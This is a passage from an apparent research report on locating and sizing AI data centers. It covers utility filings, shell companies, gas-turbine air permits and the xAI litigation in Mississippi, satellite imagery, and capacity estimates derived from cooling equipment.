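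According to WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026), Meta objected that the request was burdensome, that this information was neither relevant nor necessary to the commission's decision, and that disclosing it could reveal proprietary information or technology and expose the company to business risks. Entergy and the commission's staff had also opposed the subpoena. Jean-Paul Coussan, the commission's vice-chairman, said that the public could already follow the project's economic effects in the news and that more detailed data was not appropriate to the commission's role.

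The argument about business risk has some force, because a competitor could learn from a detailed load forecast how quickly Meta plans to add chips. The forecast would interest anyone trying to track AI computing power for the same reason. But commissions can limit access to confidential material to people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement and received approval. Susan Stevens Miller, the groups' lawyer, told the commission that she expected Meta to provide the material on those terms. The judge had found that Meta hadn't shown the information to be too sensitive for this. According to Miller, Meta also declined the judge's invitation to discuss a narrower request.

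The groups mainly argued that the commission could not judge whether seven plants were in the public interest without knowing how Meta had estimated its power demand. Coussan's reply deals mostly with jobs and investment, and news coverage of construction workers and restaurants can't be used to check a forecast of 5,000 MW.

On 12 August 2026 the commission voted three to one to cancel the subpoena, so neither the regulator nor the public received Meta's calculations. The subpoena would have given them to the regulator and the approved participants, but not necessarily to outside researchers. Miller said that about 50 people in the case could see confidential material, and that eight of the ten who could not worked for her clients. Entergy had refused to let the clients' representatives see it, and the groups were challenging the refusal separately.

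The commission has also put the application on a fast track. Arbaje writes that under this procedure, adopted in December 2025, Entergy does not have to prove that its plan is the cheapest way to meet Meta's needs. Such a proof would normally compare alternatives, which would give outsiders more information about the demand behind the plan. The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on 16 December 2026. Groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, saying the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

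### Shell companies and non-disclosure agreements

Laidley and Evest are shell companies, set up to hold a project or sign its contracts. A shell company hides its parent at first, but its name can also help an observer connect documents. Laidley dealt with the parish and signed the electricity contract with Entergy, so once Meta confirmed its role, anyone could search for Laidley and attribute the earlier records to Meta.

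The owner behind a company name can change, however. Miller describes how Beignet Investor LLC replaced Meta as Laidley's parent. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl hold 80% of the campus through Beignet. Meta holds 20% and rents the site under leases that it can leave every four years. By a strict definition, Hyperion is therefore no longer a self-built data center, although Meta develops and uses it. The ownership change also produced records, including a credit rating for $27.3 billion of Beignet's debt.

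Beignet registered in Delaware on 20 August 2025, the day the Louisiana commission approved the first three plants. Miller argues that Meta and Blue Owl were secretly preparing the change while the commission was still examining the old arrangement. The date makes advance planning very likely, but it doesn't show that Entergy knew. An observer who took the owner's name from the commission's approval could have been wrong within months. A search of Louisiana's company register would not have corrected the error, because Beignet had not registered there by January 2026.

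Non-disclosure agreements limit what officials can say about a project. Elected officials in Louisiana signed them with Meta and Entergy, according to WWNO reporting cited by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, and a campaigner told the commission in August that Governor Jeff Landry was among those who signed. Supporters usually argue that a company needs to negotiate for land and incentives without alerting competitors or driving up prices. But residents may learn about a project only after officials have made important decisions about it.

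Nondisclosure agreements delay the discovery of data centers more than they prevent it. Officials who have signed one cannot confirm who is behind a project or discuss what they know, but the developer still has to apply for permission to clear land, and the utility still has to apply for approval of its power plants. In Richland Parish, Meta's name came out about five months after Laidley's first request, when the location and the 2,262 MW were already public.

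## Air permits and on-site power plants

A data center that runs on its own gas turbines may never appear in a utility case. But turbines pollute the air, and in the United States anyone who installs a large source of air pollution normally needs a permit first. Data centers on the grid usually need one too, for their backup diesel generators. These rules also apply to companies that own their sites, so air permits are among the most useful records of a self-built data center, provided the regulator enforces the rules.

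### What an application contains

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, leaves most permitting to the states, under plans approved by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the civil rights organisation's lawsuit against xAI, describes the two relevant permits in Mississippi. Any new stationary source of common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides needs a construction permit. A major source also needs a stricter permit, which requires the applicant to accept emission limits based on the best available controls and to show by modelling that the plant won't breach the region's air quality standards.

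Checking such a model requires knowing what equipment will run and where, so permit applications contain much of what an outside observer wants. Epoch AI uses them to find the number of backup generators and the power rating of each. Many also include blueprints, the address, the number of planned buildings and the name of the owner or its subsidiary. Only some local authorities publish these documents online. A permit describes a plan, and the company may build less than the permit allows, or build it later.

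Other local documents can fill some of the gaps. Building permits usually give floor areas, and tax-abatement agreements, such as the one Epoch AI found for Crusoe's Goodnight data center, usually state the promised investment and its deadlines. A permit for Google's data center in Omaha gives the flow of water through its cooling towers, which indicates how much heat they can remove.

### From generators to IT power

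xAI's application in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Colossus 2 in Memphis, shows how the conversion works. Its subsidiary MZX Tech applied in August 2025, revised the application in January 2026 and received the permit on 11 March. The permit allows 41 permanent gas turbines. The company gives their combined capacity as 1.2 GW, according to Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, which works out at about 29 MW each.

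If this plant were the only supply and every turbine ran at once, facility power could be at most 1,200 MW. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 857 to 1,000 MW of IT power. But a site that depends on its own turbines needs some in reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. With four of the 41 in reserve, the range falls to roughly 770 to 900 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, 946 MW, is within the first range and slightly above the second. This only weakly confirms the estimate, because xAI is still building the permanent plant and also plans another data center in Southaven.

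A turbine's rating can overstate what it delivers. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement between the state and MZX, lists the temporary turbines at the same site. It gives one model a rating of 16.48 MW but an expected output of 13 MW at 59 °F and 60% humidity, which is 21% less. Turbines lose power in hotter air, so the output on a summer afternoon would be lower still.

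Applications also list how many tons of each pollutant the equipment could emit in a year, but these totals are a poor guide to generating capacity. By the NAACP's figures, 27 temporary turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while the 1,200 MW permanent plant could emit almost 425 tons. The temporary turbines would emit about ten times as much per megawatt, mainly because most of the larger ones lack the pollution controls that the permit requires.

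### Why backup generators no longer show a site's size

Backup generators used to be an easier guide to a data center's power capacity. Operators of ordinary data centers promise customers that services will stay online, so they typically bought enough generators to run the whole site, including cooling. A hypothetical permit for 100 diesel generators of 3 MW each would then suggest up to 300 MW of facility power, or 214 to 250 MW of IT power.

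The largest AI sites are increasingly exceptions to this rule. One likely reason is that a company can save the state of a training run and resume it after an outage, which makes hundreds of rarely used generators harder to justify. Another is that batteries and gas turbines can provide some of the backup power. At Abilene, for example, the backup gas plant could power less than a third of the campus.

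At Colossus 2, where turbines have been the main power supply, their capacity instead overstates demand. Their rated capacity reached about 1,775 MW in July 2026, but 946 MW of IT power would need only 1,135 to 1,324 MW including cooling.

### Memphis: more turbines than the permit covered

xAI began by installing turbines without a permit at Colossus 1. More than 30 of them powered the site for over a year before the company received its permit in July 2025, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents opponents of the turbines, had exposed their use that April by releasing aerial thermal images. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that SELC hoped the county health department would step in, and that it never did.

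The permit covered 15 turbines, fewer than half of those in the images. Cleanview counted 12 at the site in May 2026. The permit figure would therefore have been far too low as an estimate of the turbines on site in spring 2025, and slightly too high a year later.

### Southaven: an exemption for turbines on trailers

On 25 July 2025 xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it planned to install temporary turbines in Southaven to power Colossus 2, about a mile away. Four days later MDEQ replied by letter that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them mobile because they would stay on trailers, and temporary because each would be on site for less than twelve months. The first turbines arrived on 1 August, and 18 were there by the end of the month.

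SELC's lawyers argue that the federal exemption for portable engines covers much smaller generators. They add that federal rules count a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself, even if it sits on a vehicle. The EPA took a similar position in a final rule in January 2026, writing that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all" (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*). But the agency wouldn't answer Simon's questions about xAI and referred him to local authorities.

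Nearly two weeks after the EPA's rule, Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant and found 15 unpermitted turbines running. The state's inventory lists 27 at the time. The count of running turbines gives only a rough idea of their output, since the 15 smallest could deliver about 204 MW and the 15 largest about 349 MW.

State regulators approved the 41 permanent turbines in March. Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* reports that an MDEQ manager said modelling showed pollution within federal and state standards. The manager said the rules require approval in that case, even if residents object. Opponents replied that the review had left out emissions from the unpermitted turbines already at the site.

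xAI then added temporary turbines much faster than before. MDEQ confirmed in May that there were 46, according to Mississippi Today's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits*, and said that the company didn't have to report new ones. When reporters asked about a limit, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

On 30 July, the state and MZX signed an agreed order limiting temporary turbines at the site, which by then had 69. The order bars any more after 15 July and gives each turbine a retirement date, the last in July 2027. It lets 13 of them stay beyond their original twelve months, until the end of 2026, because supply problems have delayed some of the permanent turbines. MDEQ justifies this on the grounds that these 13 have controls good enough to meet the permanent plant's limits. The order also states that MZX has not violated Mississippi's permitting requirements.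 SELC said that the two sides had negotiated the order in secret, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order*.

### Reconciling the turbine counts

Published turbine counts for Southaven range from 18 to 69, mostly because xAI kept adding turbines. The order's inventory lists each turbine's arrival date, so readers can reconstruct the total for any day and compare it with counts reported at the time. Two of these counts come from the summer. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) cites 57 turbines from court filings in June, and Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) gives 59 from emails between regulators and xAI's representatives.

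| Date | Reported count | Where it came from | Count in the inventory | Rated capacity in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | NAACP, from company letters | 18 | 405 MW |
| 3 March 2026 | 27 | NAACP, from an aerial photograph | 27 | 576 MW |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | NAACP, from an aerial photograph | 37 | 876 MW |
| 2 May 2026 | 46 | MDEQ, in Mississippi Today | 51 | 1,261 MW |
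| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings, in Bot Mutiny | 58 to 60 | 1,461 to 1,506 MW |
| 14 July 2026 | 59 | Regulators' emails, in Stanciuc | 67 | 1,716 MW |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality | 69 | 1,776 MW |

The inventory comes from the company, so it isn't independent evidence, but the March photograph supports it. The April photograph shows four fewer turbines than the inventory, perhaps because the company recorded turbines when they reached the site and the analysts counted only those that looked assembled. The difference matters because every turbine that had arrived that spring by then was rated at 30 MW. Four of them total 120 MW, more than the IT power of a whole building at Abilene.

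The regulator's figures lagged too. MDEQ learned in the first week of May about turbines that had been arriving since late March, and its total of 46 was five short of the later inventory. The count of 59 appeared in the press on 14 July but matches the inventory for 9 June. That match may be a coincidence, because the emails placed most, but not all, of the 59 turbines in Southaven.

xAI had acknowledged 27 turbines in January, and critics later contrasted this with the higher totals. The inventory also shows 27 in January, from the 6th onwards, so the figure was right when the company gave it. It was badly out of date by July, after rated capacity had tripled in little more than four months. An analyst who kept using it would have concluded that the plant could power only a third of what it could.

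The count is now falling. The order required 11 turbines to stop in August, which matches xAI's statement to a court in October that it had removed "nearly a dozen". If MZX keeps to the schedule, 42 temporary turbines with a rated capacity of 1,200 MW will remain at the start of 2027. The permanent plant's figures are almost the same, at 41 turbines and 1.2 GW, so future reports could easily confuse the two fleets or count only one when both are running.

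### The lawsuit and what it made public

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX in April 2026 and asked in May for an injunction to stop the turbines until they had permits. On 15 June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams (2026). The department argued that cutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security (Gaffney, *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*).

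xAI's defence is that it had MDEQ's written approval, that the turbines are temporary and that they haven't caused violations of air quality standards. It told a federal appeals court on 12 October that an injunction would effectively stop Grok from working. It also argued that the constitution doesn't allow private groups to enforce the Clean Air Act in this way.

Judge Debra Brown has ruled against both the government and the company. On 19 October she let the Justice Department join the suit but denied it the power to end the case by itself (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has this power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

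On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She also ruled that the court didn't have to follow the state's view, even though the state had "fairly notified" xAI of it (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling lets the case continue, but it neither orders any turbine shut down nor sets a penalty.

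The dispute has produced some of the best public evidence about Colossus 2. The NAACP's brief draws on dated aerial photographs and the company's letters to MDEQ, which are public records. In its October filing, xAI says that the Southaven facilities run Grok and also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which is information a turbine permit wouldn't need to include. But xAI had an interest in stressing how many people would lose service, and it doesn't say how much capacity each developer uses.

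### Whether on-site power makes a data center easier to see

Plants like the one in Southaven are becoming more common. In *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026), Cleanview reports that announced behind-the-meter generation grew from about 90 GW in June to more than 100 GW in October. Over the same months, operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. Those two changes are better evidence of actual data centers than the announced total, because announced plants may never open. A single project can also change the total considerably. Cleanview says Amazon is behind a planned 7.65 GW gas plant in West Texas, which would be over 7% of 100 GW.

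The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) gives a much larger total of 177 GW of planned gas capacity. The two trackers published their totals within two weeks of each other in October, so growth can't explain the gap. Cleanview counts plants that serve a data center behind the meter, while the Better Data Center Project counts "bring your own power", meaning dedicated generation that a data center secures instead of relying solely on a utility. The second definition could include a plant that a data center pays for but that feeds the public grid. The trackers may also differ on which announcements are serious enough to include, and on whether to use rated capacity or firm output, the power a plant can reliably deliver. Adding the two totals would count many plants twice.

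On-site plants make a data center easier to find once construction starts. A turbine at Southaven is about the size of a family house. Privacy fabric on the fence blocks the view from the road, but the rows of turbines are visible from above. The press had almost ignored the Novva data center in West Jordan, one of the largest behind-the-meter projects in operation, but Cleanview's satellite images show four finished blocks of gas engines there. Cleanview's tracker covers more than 100 gas plants and lists the model, number, status and air permit of their generating units, which is more detail about equipment than most utility cases offer.

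A company that generates all of its own power can avoid other records, though, because no utility has to forecast its demand, defend new plants before a commission or meter its consumption. At Hyperion the utility's application became public four or five years before the last of the equipment was due. At Southaven the first turbines arrived a week after xAI wrote to the regulator, and later ones arrived without notice. Even for the permanent plant, which went through the permit process, outsiders had only about seven months between application and approval.

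The power plant may also be in a different jurisdiction from the data center. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its main power site is in Mississippi, so a search of Tennessee's air permits would have missed the plant. An observer who found only the plant would have had to work out which buildings it served. Mississippi Today describes it as supplying both of xAI's Memphis data centers. If so, assigning all 1,775 MW to Colossus 2 would overstate that site's power, even before subtracting reserve capacity.

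Most sites will probably still have some records with a utility. Cleanview ranks Anthropic among the largest buyers of on-site gas power, but the Better Data Center Project estimates that this source will supply only about a quarter of the company's contracted power. For sites that use both on-site gas and the grid, observers will need both the air permit and the grid filing.

How much warning outsiders get will depend partly on the Southaven case. If other courts and regulators adopt Brown's reading, a company will have to apply for a permit before it brings in trailer-mounted turbines, and outsiders could read about the turbines before they run. Under Mississippi's reading, the first public sign may be an aerial photograph of turbines already on the site.

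## Finding and recognising a data center in satellite images

Satellite images can reveal a data center even where no utility case or air permit does. Anyone can buy them or download lower-resolution ones for free, and the site's owner can't redact them. They work best when the observer already knows roughly where to look.

### What each resolution shows

Most of these images record reflected sunlight, so clouds or smoke can hide a site, and a finished roof hides everything under it. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers.

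| Image | Resolution | What an observer can make out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, from the European Space Agency | 10 m | Cleared land, roads, large buildings | Free |
| Google Earth | Varies, often much finer than 10 m | Individual buildings and some equipment, on dates the user can't choose | Free |
| Commercial, medium detail | 50 cm | Generators, substations, turbines and the larger cooling units | Paid |
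| Commercial, fine detail | 30 cm or better | The number of fans on each cooling unit | Paid |

One building at Abilene covers about 45,000 square metres, or about 450 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, which is enough to show when the roof goes on. A large cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across is only about half a pixel wide in the same image, but 18 pixels wide at 30 cm resolution. The fans on air-cooled chillers are much smaller. A fan one metre across would be two pixels wide at 50 cm and about three at 30 cm. Counting fans is the first step in estimating a site's power from its cooling, so observers who need to count them pay for the sharpest images.

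The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Buyers can choose an existing image or pay for a satellite to take a new one. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, but there are usually few high-resolution images of a site. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists three for a campus in Canton, Mississippi, that had been under construction for 32 months when the latest one was taken.

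Free Sentinel-2 images are enough for some purposes. Epoch AI used them to measure the area of three campuses by tracing the edge of the cleared land. It got 3.5 square kilometres for Abilene, which matches the 875 acres in a property news report, and 11 square kilometres for Meta's Hyperion. *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a webinar from the Center for Progressive Reform, a US policy group, taught campaigners to download and compare two Sentinel-2 images of the same place taken a year apart. Its software picks the least cloudy image from a 30-day window, but the user has to supply the coordinates.

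### Cooling units, generators and a substation

A large pale building with a flat roof could be many things. Epoch AI identifies modern AI data centers by three features in combination:

- **Cooling equipment** stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have grids of small ones. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each.
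- **Backup generators** are plain rectangular boxes in rows along the building. They have no fans on top, which separates them from chillers, and sometimes have visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation** in the United States usually looks like a grey slab with metal frames, transformers and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building.

Warehouses are the easiest buildings to rule out. They can be as large as data halls, but they have trucks and loading bays along their sides where a data center would have equipment. Factories are harder to rule out because some need their own substation and cooling towers, though few have enough generators to run the whole plant. The building alone may not distinguish a factory from a data center. Colossus 1, for example, occupies a former factory, and the Federation of American Scientists says its main hall might not be recognisable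 without the equipment around it.

Cryptocurrency mines are probably the facilities that most resemble AI data centers. They are also buildings full of computers that need cooling and a substation. A mine can shut down during a power cut without disrupting customers, so it has little reason to buy rows of diesel generators. A lack of generators used to be a good clue that a site was a mine, but it is becoming less reliable as the largest AI sites install less backup power.

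The three features also don't distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. The Federation of American Scientists illustrates chillers with pictures of commercial data centers in Chicago and Slough, England, which have the same kinds of equipment as AI data centers. To conclude that a site runs AI chips, an observer needs other evidence, such as the owner's statements or an unusual amount of cooling for the floor area.

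Some AI data centers have no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own accelerators. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes that campus as cooled directly by air, without external cooling infrastructure, although its notes on the two newest buildings mention cooling units beside them. An observer who relied on seeing cooling equipment could have missed New Carlisle, the second-largest AI data center in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

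A substation can also be misleading, because it may serve a neighbouring site or predate the data center. Epoch AI dates Abilene's smaller substation to 2022, two years before land clearing began for the first two buildings.

### From a county name to a confirmed site

Epoch AI started looking for Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after a New York Times report mentioned Amazon data centers in the state. It then read that some were in Madison County and searched the area on Google Earth, where it noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. Closer views showed buildings that could be data centers. Epoch AI bought a sharper image and confirmed the find when the buildings matched an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana.

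The comparison worked because Amazon repeats its designs. It also required telling Amazon's data centers apart from its other buildings, since the Canton business park's anchor tenant is an Amazon distribution center, according to the trade publication Construction Equipment Guide. A company's first data center with an unfamiliar design would have been harder to attribute.

This was a better test of recognising a data center than of finding a secret one. Amazon had announced its $10 billion investment in the county in January 2024, and the Magnolia Tribune, a Mississippi news site, placed one site on 927 acres in Canton and the other on 786 acres in Ridgeland. Someone searching for documents could have found both without any images. Epoch AI also turns to text when images fail, and often finds a more precise address in a permit.

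The images add dates and building counts. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at Canton to 2 October 2023, about three months before Amazon's announcement, and the Magnolia Tribune independently reports that contractors started that autumn. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves' *Amazon Web Services Breaks Ground on Largest Economic Development Project* (2024) dates the official ceremony to 20 May 2024. An analyst who used the ceremony as the start of construction would have underestimated the construction time by more than seven months.

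Amazon has since confirmed Epoch AI's building count at Canton but not its assessment of Ridgeland. Rozier (2026) reported in *Where do Amazon’s data centers in Mississippi stand?* that five buildings were operating at Canton. In *Amazon Ridgeland*, Epoch AI judged four buildings operational by 15 May 2026, with 228 MW of IT power, because their shells, generators and most of the landscaping looked complete. Less than a month later, an Amazon spokesperson told Mississippi Today that Ridgeland was "in the early stages of construction".

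Four buildings could be an early stage of a campus that Epoch AI expects to reach 840 MW. But according to the article, Canton is Amazon's only operating data center in the state. The images are good evidence that the four buildings exist and look finished, but weaker evidence that any computers in them were running.

### How much warning construction gives

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight observable stages: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Free images are usually enough to see the clearing and the roofs. Detailed images of the foundations, taken before the roof covers them, can be worth buying even years later because they may show where the rows of server racks will stand.

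Commissioning happens mostly indoors. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and later if the cooling or power equipment isn't ready. Its estimates of this delay for individual Amazon buildings range from about five to nine months. Many of those estimates rely on how long similar buildings seemed to take, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the 150-day assumption is right.

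The longest warning that satellite images can give is the time from land clearing to a gigawatt of facility power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years, and Epoch AI (2025) summarised its findings as gigawatt sites taking potentially two years or less. The completion dates behind these figures were forecasts, because Epoch AI didn't expect the first gigawatt site until early 2026. Its more recent estimates put three sites above a gigawatt, assuming the ratios of facility power to IT power used earlier.

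| Site | Clearing began | First computers running | One gigawatt reached | Months from clearing to a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | June 2026 | 15 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 29 |

Only Colossus 2 took less than two years. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's AI business began clearing land next to an existing building, so it didn't have to wait for a first shell to be built. Epoch AI's overview now lists the site at 1,246 MW of IT power, up from 946 MW in June. Abilene's date is less certain than the other two because it depends on the last two buildings having progressed as quickly as an earlier one.

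Forecasts based on construction progress can be too optimistic. GlobeSt reported that Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio would exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026. Epoch AI's current estimate is 676 MW of IT power, or about 811 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.2. Even if some of the gap comes from changes in Epoch AI's methods, Prometheus is probably well behind the forecast.

An observer who relies only on images gets less warning than the table suggests, because cleared land could be for a warehouse. At Abilene, Epoch AI first notes chillers beside a building in an image from June 2025, three months before that building was fully operational and 16 months before the campus reached a gigawatt. At Colossus 2, an image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, six weeks before the first cluster started and nine months before the site reached a gigawatt. The equipment may have arrived earlier,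 since detailed images are infrequent. For both sites, news reports and filings gave observers a reason to watch before the equipment was in place.

Converting an existing building can shorten the warning time further. xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days, without having to clear a field or put up a new hall. Amazon is converting a former Delphi factory in Clinton, Mississippi, according to the Office of Governor Tate Reeves. At such sites, the first visible sign may be the cooling equipment or generators.

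Even frequent images can be interpreted in different ways. Epoch AI's page for New Carlisle describes the land for buildings 19 to 32 as bare in June 2026, with no foundations visible. But the same page forecasts that those buildings will open in March 2028, by adding 22 months to May, when it says several foundations were visible. If the June description is right, the buildings will probably open later.

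### What images showed at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by Khazna Data Centers, the company building it. Khazna is building it as a single 100 MW facility with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna rents space to others, so this isn't a self-built data center, but its press releases contained dated claims that the Federation could check. The study used eight free images from May 2024 to November 2025, six from Google Earth and two from Sentinel-2.

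Satellite images supported the first claim. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the site's perimeter and a dark line across the soil. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was a road under construction.

Satellite images do not support the second claim. A press release of 21 April 2025, reproduced in Mid-East.info's *Khazna Expands Infrastructure to Accelerate UAE’s Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, described the steel structures as "now complete". An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground in the east. Later images make it very unlikely that the builders completed the steelwork in the 18 days between that image and the press release. On 28 May they still appeared to be laying concrete over the foundation layer. Around 22 August the frame was only nearing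 completion, and the eastern end still had exposed foundations.

By "steel structures", Khazna may have meant something narrower than the whole building's frame. The study allows for this, but also suggests that the company may have timed the announcement to make construction look further along than it was. The images can show what stood on the site, but not which explanation is right.

Khazna also postponed the opening. In an October 2024 announcement carried by the business news site Zawya, it said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The April 2025 press release, which seems to have exaggerated the steelwork, gave December 2026 for an initial phase, at least 15 months later. The later date is more realistic according to the study, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The 3 April image showed unfinished foundations less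 than six months before the original opening date, so an observer who saw it when it was taken could have doubted that date before Khazna changed it.

Ajman was a convenient case because its location was public and the images already existed. The study concludes that images are better for tracking construction at known sites than for finding unknown sites or monitoring operations. Old images are easier to get than new ones, a completed site changes little from above, and even very large data centers may look too generic to recognise without prior information. The author, a trained imagery analyst, had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent judgement of that method.

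Detailed images of large areas are also expensive. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, so one set of images of the whole county would cost around $28,000 even at $15 per square kilometre. At that price, one set covering the contiguous United States would cost over $100 million, excluding the cost of examining the images or buying a second set to see what had changed. Software could help search free images, but they lack the detail needed to recognise most of the equipment.

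Analysts sometimes find data centers by chance when the search area is small. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers it hadn't known about.

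## Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

An observer can estimate how much power a data center's computers need from its outdoor cooling equipment, because each kilowatt the computers use becomes about a kilowatt of heat, and the site must be able to remove all of it on the hottest days. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel et al., 2025) ranks cooling as a data center's second-largest capital cost after the electrical system, excluding the computers. Owners therefore have a reason not to buy much more cooling than they need, though they usually install some spare units.

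### How the equipment works and how it looks from above

Cooling capacity is measured in megawatts of heat removed, not electricity used. The table gives typical capacities from Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis.

| Equipment | How it removes heat | What an image shows | Capacity of a large unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | A refrigeration cycle, with fans that blow the heat into the air | A box with a grid of small fans | About 2 MW, with 18 fans |
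| Cooling tower | Evaporation of water | A block with one or a few large fans | 7–8 MW, sometimes over 10 MW |
| Dry cooler | Fans that blow air over closed coils of warm water | Rows or arrays of fans, small or large | Up to 2 MW, with more than 20 fans |
| Outside-air cooling | Fans that draw air through the building | Filters, louvres and roof vents | No separate unit to count |

A chiller works like a large refrigerator. Warm water from the data hall boils a refrigerant, a fluid with a low boiling point. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outside air. In an air-cooled chiller, fans blow outside air over coils that hold the vapour, which gives up its heat, turns back into liquid and returns to be boiled again. The 18-fan model in the table uses 500 kW of electricity to remove 2 MW of heat when the outside air is at 35 °C, so mistaking its cooling capacity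 for its electricity use would give a figure four times too high.

Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of view of satellites. They transfer their heat to a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower outside. The tower sprays the water over a filling material while a fan moves air through it, and the water that evaporates carries the heat away. Some sites, including a large Google campus in Belgium, use no chillers.

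A dry cooler uses neither a compressor nor evaporation. It saves water, but it can't cool its water below the outside air temperature, and a fan of a given size removes less heat than it would on a tower. The two can look very similar from above, and confusing them has caused the worst known error in this kind of estimate.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of products. It predicts a unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the whole unit, with different models for chillers and towers. A short formula then gives the power available to the computers:

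IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment. It is between 1 and the site's peak PUE. For example, 100 chillers of 1.7 MW each could remove 170 MW of heat, which would support about 155 MW of IT power with an overhead of 1.1.

The main uncertainty is how the owner runs the equipment. A chiller's capacity depends on air and water temperatures and on fan speed. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an image can't show fan speed, so Epoch AI has to assume typical operating conditions. Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction.

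Epoch AI's errors have been smaller in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, its model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. A further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 350 MW, the true figure would then usually be between 250 and 490 MW.

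These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data after initially finding larger errors. It may do worse on new sites. Some of the reference values are also estimates, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips. The Federation notes that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that power consumption is difficult to extract from satellite images. An accurate prediction published before the true figure was known would answer them better than these results do.

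### Google Omaha: a match with a permit

One of the almost exact results is for a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI's model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists their nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute.

Engineers convert this flow into heat using a standard unit, the cooling tower ton. A flow of 3 gallons per minute counts as one ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts:

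144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The model's estimate is only 0.6% lower. But both figures describe how much heat the towers could remove under standard conditions, and the building's computers use far less power than that. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts each of the three operating buildings at 79 MW of IT power. The formula would give 175 to 210 MW if applied to 210.5 MW with an overhead between 1 and 1.2, which is more than twice as much.

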